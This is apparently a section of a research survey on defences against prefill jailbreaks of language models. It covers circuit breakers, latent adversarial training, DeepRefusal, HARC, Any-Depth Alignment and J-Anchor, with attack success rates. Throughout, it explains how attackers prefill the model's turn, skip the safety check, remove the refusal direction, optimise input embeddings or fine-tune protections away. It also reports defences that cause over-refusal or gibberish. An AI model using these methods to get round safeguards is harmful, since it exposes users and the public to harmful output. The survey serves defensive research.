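*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to judge a draft of their own answer before replying. The method, ReSA, targets attacks that disguise a harmful request, on the theory that the answer will usually reveal the request's purpose even when the disguise can hide it. Chua and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this theory, since the harm signal returned while their models were writing the harmful answer.

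In a ReSA reply, the model starts with a marked block, where it summarises in one to five sentences what it would answer, even if the request is harmful. Still inside the block, it compares this plan with a written safety policy and decides whether to go ahead. After the block, it gives either the full answer or a refusal. The training set contains about 80,000 such replies. An uncensored model supplied the answers to harmful requests, and an ordinary one wrote the safety analyses. Over-refusal fell slightly after the training, with Llama-3.1-8B handling 97.2% of XSTest's harmless requests properly, up from 93.6%.

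#### A prefilled check

Cao and colleagues tested a prefill that opens the block and supplies an empty plan, so the model has only the request itself to judge. They combined it with plain requests and three kinds of disguised request. The average share of safe replies dropped from 96.3% to 92.7%, which the team describes as strong robustness. This means the attack success rate doubled, from 3.7% to 7.4%. For requests that another model had rewritten to get past GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 10.2% to 21.7%.

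It is also unclear where the inserted text went. The team describes adding it after the request and suggests blocking the attack by rejecting user queries that contain the special markers, which would make sense if the text was in the user's turn. A true prefill sits in the model's turn, where it might have a stronger effect. Someone running the model locally would not install the filter anyway.

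#### What happens if the attacker skips the check

In this test, the model still wrote its own safety analysis. An attacker could instead supply a finished analysis that approves the plan, or skip the analysis and begin the final answer directly. The team tested neither attack, though both are obvious next steps for someone who controls the whole reply.

Skipping the check could remove much of the protection, as emptying the reasoning stage did for GPT-OSS-120B. But overwriting the safety decision had mixed effects in *ShallowDefend*, so the outcome may depend on how the training affects the text after the decision. The final answers in ReSA's training data always follow a completed check, so they do little to teach the model to refuse without one.

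This question matters more for a faster version of ReSA, which was trained on 1,000 examples with no check so that it answers everyday questions directly. Without a prefill, it is nearly as safe as the original. But an attacker who prefills the start of a direct answer would be using a format the model was trained to produce.

The plan can leak harmful content. On plain harmful requests, the standard version's plans scored 0.62 on a safety scale from 0 to 1, while plans from a version trained with reinforcement learning, which also rewards safe plans, scored 0.99. A company can hide the plan from its customers, but anyone running the model locally can see everything it writes. This is a smaller problem than a skipped check, because a few sentences of summary reveal less than a full answer.

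### What the tests covered

The four methods faced quite different openings, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

| Method | Openings used in training | Openings used in the prefill test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training (BCT) | All 23 survey strategies, on ClearHarm requests | 50 request–opening pairs from AdvBench, with no strategy reported as held out |
| Safe role | None | One fixed agreement |
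| RECAP | Unsafe reasoning from one model | Unsafe reasoning from other models, full replacement and repeated resets |
| Answer-then-check (ReSA) | None | An empty plan inside the check |

Consistency training has the lowest rate and the widest range of training openings, but its test provides the least evidence about new strategies. The role-trained models had never seen a prefill in training, so their improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is evidence of transfer, but only to one opening.

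That opening was also weak. Generic agreements did badly in the survey, and before any extra training, the Qwen3-4B chat model complied with only 2% of requests when given this one. The larger Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every request once Dotsinski and Eustratiadis reformatted their opening. The two results come from different models and judges, but a 2% success rate for one fixed sentence is poor evidence that a model resists prefills.

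Researchers have paid even less attention to the depth of the injected text and to whether it falls in the reasoning or the answer. BCT trains only at positions within its own openings, so it gives no direct protection after several hundred tokens of harmful text. RECAP trains on inserted reasoning, and its main prefill test also inserts reasoning, so neither covers an attacker who leaves the reasoning empty and starts the answer. A more convincing experiment would leave whole strategies out of training, then test them at several depths, in both the reasoning and the answer, with repeated attempts at each request. Pang and colleagues do not report repeated attempts at the same request, so their rates are weak evidence of how often an attacker who samples a hundred replies would succeed.

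## Training the internal signals behind refusal

A model still detects a harmful request after a prefill, but the prefill keeps that detection from leading to a refusal. Several methods therefore train the activations behind refusal and harmful text, so that safety depends less on the first words of the reply. Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal have each brought the success rate of simple prefills on Llama 3 8B below 7%, but fail-closed alignment left the same model almost fully exposed. Nobody has reported a prefill test of the newest method, HARC.

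Ordinary fine-tuning compares the words the model predicts with the words the developer wants. The methods in this section also use the model's internal activations, either by including them in the loss or by disturbing them while the model learns to refuse. Both approaches change the weights, which are all the developer releases. Developers can also steer activations while a model runs, but anyone running the model locally can leave the steering out.

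Circuit breakers, DeepRefusal and HARC change the weights through a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable numbers that the developer can add to the original weights after training. HARC's adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 84 million trainable numbers, about 1% of the model's size.

### Rerouting harmful activations

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which are trained with a technique called representation rerouting. The technique changes the activations that accompany harmful text until the model can no longer continue that text properly.

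One of the two training sets contains harmful answers. Llama 3 usually refuses harmful requests, so for that model the team deleted the request from some examples, which makes the model process the harmful answer without the request first triggering a refusal. The other set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, some refusals.

A frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training. Write a₀ for the original's activation at a chosen layer and a for the new model's. The loss on harmful text is

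max(0, cos(a, a₀))

and on everything else it is the distance

‖a − a₀‖

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4). The activation being trained, a, starts at the same value, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training moves a to (4, −3), the cosine is (12 − 12)/25 = 0 and the loss is also 0. Later layers then receive a vector at right angles to the one they normally use to write the harmful answer.

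The weight on the first loss falls from α to α/2 during training, while the weight on the second rises from 0 to α/2. Training therefore begins by disrupting the harmful activations and gradually gives more weight to preserving the rest.

In the team's tests, prefills succeeded 84.9% of the time on the original Llama 3 8B and 3.3% after the training. On Mistral-7B the rate fell from 95.0% to 4.9%, while prefills succeeded 46.9% of the time on a version of Mistral trained against suffixes found by search. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. The training also reduced harmful function calls by more than 80% when software forced the model to begin its reply with the name of a harmful function, which is much like a prefill.

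The activations suggest why the method works against prefills. When Zou and colleagues prefilled the hardened Llama model's response with a harmful opening, the model's activations began to diverge from the original model's partway through the opening, before it had generated anything. In one Mistral example, the activations diverged only after generation started.

The loss responds to harmful text however it came about, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate the attacker's wording, although the training data must cover the type of harm. The team trained separate models on six categories of harm. Protection was strong within the category a model was trained on, but protection against other categories depended largely on how similar they were to it. Training on cybercrime transferred less well than training on a broad category of harmful and illegal activities.

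### Training against disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training lets a simulated attacker tamper with the activations while the model learns to refuse. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used triples of a harmful request x, a refusal r and a harmful answer h. At four layers spread through the network, the attacker adds a disturbance δ to the activations, chosen to minimise

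−log P(h | x, δ) − log(1 − P(r | x, δ))

subject to a limit on the size of δ. In other words, it looks for the small change that makes the harmful answer most likely and the refusal least likely. The model's weights then change to minimise the same expression with h and r swapped:

−log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(h | x, δ))

A further loss term, computed on harmless conversations without the disturbance, keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Training alternates between adjusting the disturbance and updating the model, so the full procedure took about nine times as much compute as refusal training alone.

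On Llama 3 8B, prefills succeeded 48.8% of the time before training. Refusal training with both terms of the second expression but no disturbance reduced that to 13.5%. Adding disturbances to both the activations and the vectors that represent the input tokens reduced it to 6.8%. The team added both kinds of disturbance at once on this model, so the result doesn't show how much the disturbed activations contributed. The score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

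The simulated attack is quite different from a prefill, because it disturbs only the activations of the request, which a prefill leaves unchanged. Some of the protection may come instead from the term that makes the harmful answer less likely, since that term can affect words well inside the answer. Aiming the simulated attack at a particular harmful answer also seems to matter, because the trained model did much worse against prefills when the attack was meant only to prevent a refusal.

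### Removing the refusal direction at random

A chat model's refusals depend heavily on one direction in its activations, roughly the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Without that direction, most chat models comply with harmful requests. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that attacks in the user's turn also weaken the signal along this direction, so they simulated attacks in general by removing it. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at random places during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway.

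To remove a direction, the software subtracts the part of the activation that points along it. If the refusal direction is the first axis, the activation (5, 2) becomes (0, 2). In each training pass, the software selects each layer with probability 0.5, and each token within a selected layer with probability 0.5, so it alters any given activation about a quarter of the time. The loss on a harmful request is then

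−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ; activations with random removals)

This is the recovery loss of Qi and colleagues, computed on a damaged model. The number of harmful tokens, k, ranges from 20 to 25, except in some examples that have none. The training set has 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Training takes about 45 minutes on one data-centre chip. The released model is intact, with both the original refusal signal and whatever the training built to replace it.

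Xie and colleagues also ran several other defences through the same prefill test. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 86.8% | 30.1% | 95.8% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary refusal examples | 82.7% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 10.0% |
| Recovery examples (Qi's method) | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.6% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
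| Latent adversarial training | 0.0% | – | – | – |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

DeepRefusal's protection against prefills comes almost entirely from its recovery examples. When the team left them out and kept the random removals, prefills succeeded 83.7% of the time on Llama 3 8B, about as often as after ordinary refusal training. The removals can even make the defence less effective. Prefills succeeded 76.2% of the time in a variant that recalculated the refusal direction during training, apparently with the recovery examples still included.

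Random removal is much more useful against other attacks. When the attacker removes the refusal direction from Llama 3's activations, the attack succeeds 77.7% of the time against the model trained on recovery examples alone and 0.2% of the time against the DeepRefusal model. Harmful requests disguised as programming tasks succeed 46.7% and 0.2% of the time, respectively. On Mistral, however, the disguised requests still succeed 73.5% of the time after DeepRefusal.

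Over-refusal increases with more removal. On a set of harmless but sensitive requests, Llama 3 refused 20.0% after training without removals, 28.5% with the chosen removal probability of 0.5, and 49.5% when the software removed the direction everywhere.

### Several independent routes to refusal

Engineers call a system fail-closed if a fault leaves it in its safe state, like a lock that stays shut when the power goes out. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* argues that refusal in current models fails open, because losing one direction disables it. It proposes training several routes to refusal, each of which works without the others.

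Training runs in ten rounds. In each round, the software finds a direction whose removal makes the current model comply, adds it to a list and removes every direction on the list from the activations. The model then has to learn to refuse without any of them. In round i the loss is

−log P(r | x; directions 1 to i removed) + KL( P₀(· | x′), P(· | x′) )

where x is a harmful request, r a refusal, x′ a harmless request, P₀ the original model and P the model in training. The second term, with no directions removed, compares the two models' predictions throughout a harmless reply. The researchers had each model write its own refusals, because refusals written by a different model led to much weaker protection.

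In the trained Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model whose training removed only the latest direction in each round, the share rose to 97%. The result does not show that the trained model has ten separate routes to refusal, because only the first five directions responded noticeably to harmful requests. The researchers suspect that later rounds build refusal in ways that no single direction captures.

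Six kinds of attack in the user's turn succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five models. The average success rate of prefills fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but results varied widely between models. Prefills of any length succeeded at most 5.5% of the time against two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5-14B. Llama 3 8B, where they succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, accounts for about four fifths of the 21.7% average.

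Llama 3 8B was also the model the method protected best against attacks in the user's turn, which succeeded 0.5% of the time on average. A model can evidently have several ways to begin a refusal and still not refuse once a prefill has begun the answer. This is probably because the loss trains the model to refuse directly after the request but never after harmful text. DeepRefusal without recovery examples has the same gap, and it left Llama 3 8B just as vulnerable. Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and the full DeepRefusal all include harmful answers in training, and all three protected this model.

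Harmful answers in training can't be the whole explanation, since the Gemma 2 and Qwen models became resistant without them. Earlier Gemma models already tended to switch to refusing after a harmful opening, so fail-closed training may have strengthened behaviour that Llama 3 lacks. The paper doesn't test this.

### Coupling harm to refusal

Chua and colleagues found that a model can register harm without refusing. They built on this finding with HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling), which trains the model so that its signals for harm and refusal appear together.

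The team first calculates four directions. Two are for harm and refusal at the end of the request, and two are for harm and refusal in the reply, averaged over its first 32 tokens. For a harmful request, the loss at each of these places is

max(0, 0.5 − cos(a, v_harm)) + max(0, 0.5 − cos(a′, v_refuse))

where v_harm and v_refuse are the two directions and a and a′ are the activations compared with them. The loss reaches zero when both cosines are at least 0.5. If the harm signal is already at 0.6 and the refusal signal is at 0.1, the first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss instead penalises any positive cosine. Two more terms teach ordinary refusals and hold the model to its original answers on harmless requests.

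The software applies the loss at only two to four layers and recalculates the directions every 200 steps because training shifts them. The loss involves only a few directions, so it should leave most of each activation unchanged.

After the training, the average harm score for four attacks that disguise the request fell from 0.43 to 0.09 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.63 to 0.13 on Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over-refusal on Llama also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% of harmless XSTest requests. The method also worked on models with about 70 billion parameters.

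Chua and colleagues considered only attackers who write in the user's turn, so they report no prefill results. HARC might still help against prefills, because a prefill leaves the harm signal at the end of the request in place and HARC ties that signal to refusal. But fail-closed training strengthened refusal at the same point and didn't help Llama 3. HARC's losses on the reply could help where fail-closed training didn't if they covered harmful text. However, the training data pair harmful requests with refusals, so the model may never be trained on the kind of text a prefill supplies.

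Also, HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that already exists. When harmful requests were written as code, this signal was almost absent in the request and weak in the reply, and these requests remained the most successful attack on both models.

### Differences between models

Circuit breakers worked well on Llama 3 and Mistral, the two language models on which Zou and colleagues developed the settings. When Chua's team applied them to Llama 3.1 8B, the average harm score of the disguised requests fell from 0.43 to 0.12. On Qwen2.5-7B it fell only from 0.63 to 0.51, even after the team trained for more than three times as many steps, more than tripled the loss strength and tried different layers.

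One reason may be that models arrange these signals differently. In the reply, Chua's team measured a cosine similarity of 0.27 between the harm and refusal directions in a late layer of Llama and 0.69 in the same layer of Qwen. A loss aimed at fixed layers will therefore act on differently arranged signals in the two models. The effects of combining methods are also hard to predict. Adding preference training (DPO) after HARC cut Llama's harm score from 0.09 to 0.02 but doubled Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.26.

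In the test by Xie and colleagues, 17.5% of prefills succeeded against the original Gemma 7B and 95.8% against the original Mistral, so a rate near zero is a much smaller change for Gemma. Extra training can also make a model more vulnerable. Training on ordinary refusal examples raised Llama 2's rate from 30.1% to 64.5%.

All the prefill results in this section come from models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* excludes reasoning models and warns that they may refuse through mechanisms its method doesn't act on.

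### Broken and evasive text

The circuit-breaker loss pushes harmful activations away from their original direction without specifying where they should go, and it includes no text for the model to write instead. According to Xie and colleagues, the model then tends to write gibberish. A judge rightly scores gibberish as harmless, and the attacker can't use it, so the low attack success rates are real in that sense.

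When a harmless request triggers the circuit breakers, the user gets nonsense, whereas a refusal would at least tell them what happened. Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers raised the refusal rate on everyday conversations from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. They suggest that an operator could detect the break in the activations, stop the reply and show a message, though this again depends on whoever runs the model.

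RepBend, a relative of circuit breakers that Chua's team retrained for comparison, had the lowest harm score of any method on Qwen2.5-7B (0.02), but it refused every harmless request in both over-refusal tests. Latent adversarial training also increased over-refusal in the fail-closed experiments, though less severely. Llama 2 answered 72% of a sample of harmless XSTest requests before the training and 10% after it.

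Some common measures of over-refusal would miss broken text. The fail-closed experiments counted a harmless request as answered if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase, and Sheshadri and colleagues used much the same test. A model that replied to every request with nonsense would therefore have a compliance rate of 100%, and its attack success rate would be zero.

A test of answer quality detects both faults. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.10 out of 1 on MT-Bench after training with RepBend, compared with 0.82 before. MT-Bench doesn't test legitimate prefills, though.

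### Optimising against a fixed defence

A developer can't change a model's weights after releasing them. An attacker who has the weights can search for an input that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible. No part of the defence is secret, so the attacker can also calculate how any small change to the input affects both the answer and the internal signals that the defence relies on.

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) attacked models trained with circuit breakers by manipulating the vectors that represent input tokens. Anyone running a model locally can supply vectors that don't correspond to any real token. Zou's team had tried such an attack, which they called unrealistically strong, and reported success rates of 9.6% on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral after the training. Schwinn reached 100% with a few simple changes to the attack. The models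 could therefore still produce harmful answers, although an ordinary prefill rarely obtained them.

Latent adversarial training has a similar limit. It prepares the model for disturbances only up to a chosen size, and a real attack may exceed that size.

A defence can also look stronger than it is if developers run only one test. Xie's team attacked the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 by removing a refusal direction from its activations. The attack succeeded 1.2% of the time with a direction calculated from the hardened model and 48.0% of the time with one calculated from the original model. No prefill in the same study broke the version with latent adversarial training, but removing the direction calculated from that version itself succeeded 91.0% of the time.

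The fail-closed researchers report some evidence to the contrary. They ran three search-based attacks directly against each hardened model. No attack succeeded on more than 4% of requests on the five main models, although one reached 10% on a sixth, Granite 4.1 8B. The researchers also tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request on two models. This succeeded for 98% of requests on the original Llama 2 and 14% on the hardened version, and most of the successes on the hardened version came within 1,200 tries.

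Those attacks all worked through the user's turn, and many automated searches optimise only for an agreeable first sentence. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis noticed that a search can get that sentence from Gemma and still fail because the model then refuses. A low success rate may therefore mean that the search had the wrong target. They know of no test of circuit breakers or latent adversarial training against text found by automated search and placed in the model's own turn. They expect such text to be harder to resist than a plain prefill because the search can adapt to the defence.

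Chua's team likewise did not test attacks designed around HARC's directions. It did test further training, and about 160 harmful examples were enough to return a HARC-trained Llama to its original behaviour, whereas circuit breakers remained partly effective until about 400. The team attributes this to HARC changing only a small part of each activation. The small change keeps side effects low but also leaves an attacker less to undo.

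## Checks that run while the model is generating

With a decoding-time check, the software that runs the model tests or corrects each reply as the model writes it. Training, by contrast, has to prepare the model in advance for every opening an attacker might insert. The best checks hold the success rate of prefills to a few percent on most models, even after 500 tokens of inserted harmful text. A model trained on recovery examples often failed at that depth. But the checks work only where the operator chooses to run them, so they can help a hospital or a hosting company but can't stop someone who runs the same weights at home with other software.

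### Making the model start its turn again

Safety training teaches a model to refuse directly after the marker that opens its turn. In Any-Depth Alignment, which appeared in 2025 and then at the ICLR 2026 conference, Zhang and colleagues showed that the same marker can trigger a refusal in the middle of a reply. Their method leaves the weights unchanged and adds a few steps to generation:

1. The model writes as usual until it reaches a checkpoint, for instance every 100 tokens.
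2. The software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far. It reuses the model's stored calculations, so the model doesn't have to process the text again.
3. The software adds the marker that opens the model's turn to the end of the copy.
4. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens.
5. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal to the user and ends the reply. Otherwise it deletes the copy, and the original reply continues.

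The team calls this version rethinking. The model's context contains the request and the harmful text, followed by the marker after which it learned to refuse. The marker probably also helps by interrupting the unfinished sentence, which would otherwise make the model more likely to comply.

A second version replaces the 20 tokens with a linear probe. The model processes the inserted marker once, and the software reads the activation a of one token in it, often the word that names the model's role, at a layer near the middle of the network. The probe then computes

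P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where σ is the logistic function and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the probe classifies the text as harmful, the software stops the reply. The team trained each probe on about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, sampled every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of the reply. On conversations held out of the training, the probes were more than 99.5% accurate.

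Probes that read the last token the model had written were consistently less accurate than probes that read the inserted marker. In Llama 3.1 8B, as replies grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to tell apart at the marker but harder at the last written token. In one example on Gemma 2, internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer and then became active at the marker.

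### Depth, false alarms and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. The probe stopped nearly all harmful replies at every length, on models from Llama 2 to GPT-OSS. Rethinking depends more on how well the model has learned to refuse. Its refusal rate exceeded 95% on most well-trained models but was lower on a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where the probe still worked almost perfectly. Rethinking also works without access to activations, so it can be used on closed models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, and rethinking raised that to over 95% even after 500.

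The table gives the team's results for Gemma-2-9B, including those for two separate guard models and for a method that asks the model whether its previous response was harmful. The middle column gives the range over four sets of harmful requests.

| Check | Harmful replies stopped after a 500-token prefill | Harmless XSTest requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 79–94% | 6.2% |
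| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Asking the model about its own reply | 95–99% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) | 91–95% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8 billion parameters) | 96–99.6% | 8.6% |

The last column counts only alarms from the check. Gemma by itself refuses 14.0% of these harmless requests, so users would see more refusals than the table shows. On seven ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics and coding, the probe flagged at most 1.8% of the questions.

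The experiment may overstate how well the probe works, because the harmful answers in its training data and the prefills in the test came from the same GPT model, which the team had fine-tuned to misbehave. The probe could therefore have learned to detect that model's writing style as well as harmful content. Style can't explain all of the results, though, because the probe also cut the success of four attacks in the user's turn from over 50% to 2% on Gemma-2-9B, and in those attacks Gemma wrote the harmful text itself.

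A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the reply is. A guard model has to read the whole reply, which took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for 10,000 tokens. Since one probe check takes about as much computation as generating one token, checking every 25 tokens adds roughly 4%. Rethinking can add 20 tokens per check, so it adds up to 20% with a check every 100 tokens and up to 80% with a check every 25.

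The probe also keeps working after ordinary fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps on harmless instructions, it still stopped more than 99% of harmful replies at a depth of 100 tokens. The model trained on recovery examples had lost most of its protection after 50 steps.

### Restoring the refusal signal

Any-Depth Alignment interrupts a reply that has already become harmful. J-Anchor (Yang et al., 2026) adjusts the model's activations, without changing its weights, so that the model itself refuses.

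Yang and colleagues read the activations with the Jacobian lens, a 2026 technique that estimates which words an activation in a middle layer will make more likely later. The lens measures how small changes at that layer affect the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The team chose refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and words about harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They then used the lens in reverse to find the directions in the activations that promote those words. At each layer they kept several directions for refusal and one for harm.

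Each direction gets a score z, which measures how many standard deviations the activation's alignment with that direction is above the average for harmless conversations.

#### Refusal fades before harm does

The team tracked the harm and refusal signals token by token through the prefill. Both weakened as the prefill grew longer, but the refusal signal weakened much faster. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen in harmless conversations, while the harm signal was still above that level. The refusal signal recovered more strongly during generation in failed attacks than in successful ones.

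This fits Kwon's finding that a model can detect harm and still comply. It also shows that the refusal signal is present when the reply begins and fades as the model processes the attacker's words. A defence can therefore record the signal before it fades.

#### The anchor, the gate and the correction

J-Anchor takes its reading, called the anchor, at the token in the opening marker that names the model's role. The prefill comes after this token, so it can't alter the anchor.

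A gate then determines whether the software intervenes. At each of three layers, the software takes the larger of the main refusal score and the harm score, then averages the three results. If the average is 0.75 or lower, the model answers normally.

If the gate opens, each refusal direction uᵢ gets a target

tᵢ = ρ × max(rᵢ, h)

where rᵢ is the anchor's score for that direction, h is its harm score, and ρ is 2 or 3 depending on the model. At each later token, the software changes the activation a to

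a + ‖a‖ × Σᵢ σᵢ × max(0, tᵢ − zᵢ) × uᵢ

Here zᵢ is the current score, ‖a‖ is the length of the activation, and σᵢ is the standard deviation that converts scores back into the activation's scale. The sum includes only directions with a positive target. The software makes this correction in every layer that has a Jacobian lens and lies between 40% and 85% of the model's depth.

Suppose a direction has an anchor score of 2, the harm score is 1.5 and ρ is 3. The target is then 6. If the prefill has pulled the current score down to 0.5, the gap is 5.5. With σᵢ at 0.02, the software adds a push along that direction equal to 11% of the activation's length. Once the model is generating freely, the software corrects a direction only when its score falls below the anchor score of 2.

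With these settings, J-Anchor is set to raise the weakened signal to two or three times its strength before the attack, so it relies on the gate to avoid strengthening the signal on harmless requests.

#### Results after 500 inserted tokens

Across three models and three sets of requests, an attack using one short, fixed prefill succeeded 54% to 89% of the time without a defence and at most 3.8% of the time with J-Anchor. When the prefill was 500 tokens of harmful text from an abliterated copy of Gemma 3, the attack succeeded 83% to 94% of the time without a defence and at most 2.5% of the time with J-Anchor. It still succeeded 65% to 94% of the time in that test against three older methods that steer activations.

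A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, was harder to protect. The table shows the success of the 500-token prefills on StrongREJECT requests and includes the team's own runs of Any-Depth Alignment.

| Model | No defence | Any-Depth, rethinking | Any-Depth, probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
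| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

The Any-Depth probe's results also bear on the worry about writing style. These prefills came from a different model than the probe's training data did, yet the probe caught nearly all of them on three of the four models.

To find out which part of J-Anchor matters, the team applied the same correction along random directions. The 500-token attack then succeeded 80.5% of the time on Llama and 53.0% on Qwen3-8B, so the choice of direction matters for those two models. On Gemma 4 it succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so almost any disturbance of that size stops Gemma from giving a harmful answer. Directions computed the usual way, by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests, worked almost as well as those from the Jacobian lens on every model, and the attack succeeded 4.5% of the time on Llama and 17.9% on Qwen3-8B. Most of the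 benefit therefore seems to come from the anchor and the correction rule, with the lens contributing less.

### Which method refuses fewer harmless requests

Yang and colleagues report that, on most models, J-Anchor refuses fewer harmless requests than Any-Depth Alignment, but this result depends on the judge. The table gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that each system refused, first according to WildGuard, the team's main judge, and then a DeepSeek model.

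| Model | No defence | Any-Depth, rethinking | Any-Depth, probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% / 6.8% | 40.8% / 11.6% | 8.4% / 6.8% | 7.6% / 7.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 18.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% | 16.0% / 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% / 4.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 40.8% / 4.8% | 6.4% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% / 2.8% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 21.2% / 3.2% | 5.6% / 5.2% |

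J-Anchor scores far better than the probe on three of the four models when WildGuard is the judge, but the probe scores slightly better on all four when DeepSeek is. WildGuard seems to overcount refusals in some cases. On a second set of harmless requests, it classed 22% of the undefended Llama's replies as refusals, compared with 1% for the DeepSeek judge.

The DeepSeek judge may also have missed some harmless answers that the probe cut off, because it may count a truncated answer as a genuine attempt to help. Scores on the MATH500 mathematics problems suggest that the probe did interrupt harmless answers. Qwen3.5-4B scored 92% without a defence, 90% with J-Anchor and 80% with the probe. Yang's team trained its own probes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 because the original team had released none, so these probes may be worse than those in the first study.

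Rethinking refused more requests than J-Anchor under both judges, but the comparison was uneven. Yang's team used a broader list of refusal phrases to check responses to harmless requests than responses to harmful ones, which raises rethinking's count of false alarms without raising its count of successful detections.

Neither team measured false alarms on legitimate prefills, such as the opening of a JSON record. J-Anchor should handle such prefills well, because its gate checks only the request and does not intervene if the request looks harmless.

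### Monitors that read only the request

A monitor can also make its whole decision before the reply begins. Kwon recommends running a safety classifier at that point, since text in the reply can't affect a result based only on the request. Such a monitor runs once per request and needs no special handling for long prefills.

J-Anchor's gate works this way, and its results suggest that the approach is sound for plainly worded requests. Attack success fell to a few percent, which would be very unlikely if the gate had stayed shut for many of those requests.

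Disguised requests are harder to detect. In Zhang and colleagues' data, activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the request and separated only as the reply grew. They conclude that a reading at the end of the request is sometimes insufficient. An attacker can also combine a reworded request with a prefill, which the J-Anchor experiments did not test. If the rewording kept the gate shut, J-Anchor would make no correction.

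A monitor that runs throughout the reply has more evidence than one that checks only the request. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks how a model's activations change as it generates, without training a separate safety model. An operator could also combine the approaches, checking the request once to catch obvious cases early and using a probe to catch harm that appears only in the answer.

### Changing the token probabilities

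Safety-aware decoding acts at the last step, when the software chooses the next token. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed that refusal words often remain among a model's likely next tokens even when an attack has made a word of agreement the most likely. Their method makes the refusal words more likely.

It needs a second, more cautious version of the model, called the expert. The team made one by fine-tuning the original on refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each step, the software looks only at tokens that both versions rank highly and gives each token v the score

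p(v) + α × (p′(v) − p(v))

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's and α is 3. Suppose the original gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "I", the start of a refusal, 0.1, while the expert gives them 0.1 and 0.6. "Sure" then scores 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9 and "I" scores 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6, so the software picks "I". On a harmless request, the two versions mostly agree and the scores change little.

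The software does this only for the first two tokens of the reply, which keeps the extra time to 3% on Llama 2 and 7% on Vicuna. On Vicuna, the method cut the success rates of six attacks in the user's turn from 40–100% to at most 9%.

None of those attacks was a prefill, and SafeDecoding is poorly suited to prefills because it protects the first two tokens of the response, which the attacker has already written. An operator could apply it to the first two tokens after the prefill instead. But the expert learned to refuse directly after a request, so it too might continue a harmful opening. Even without a prefill, the model refused and then agreed anyway in 31 of 250 responses that Xu and colleagues examined. The method also needs an expert for each model, and *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) had to train new ones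 before testing SafeDecoding on Qwen and Mistral.

### A token that discards the reply

Backtracking combines training with a software rule. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University taught models to write a special reset token when their reply turns unsafe, followed by a safe reply. The software deletes everything up to and including the token before the user sees the answer.

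The first stage of training minimises

−log P(reset, r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − log P(r | x)

where x is the request, r is a safe reply and the h's are the start of an unsafe one. The first term is a recovery example with a reset token at the turning point. A safety classifier checks that the unsafe opening really contains something unsafe, which avoids teaching the model to reset after a few innocent words.

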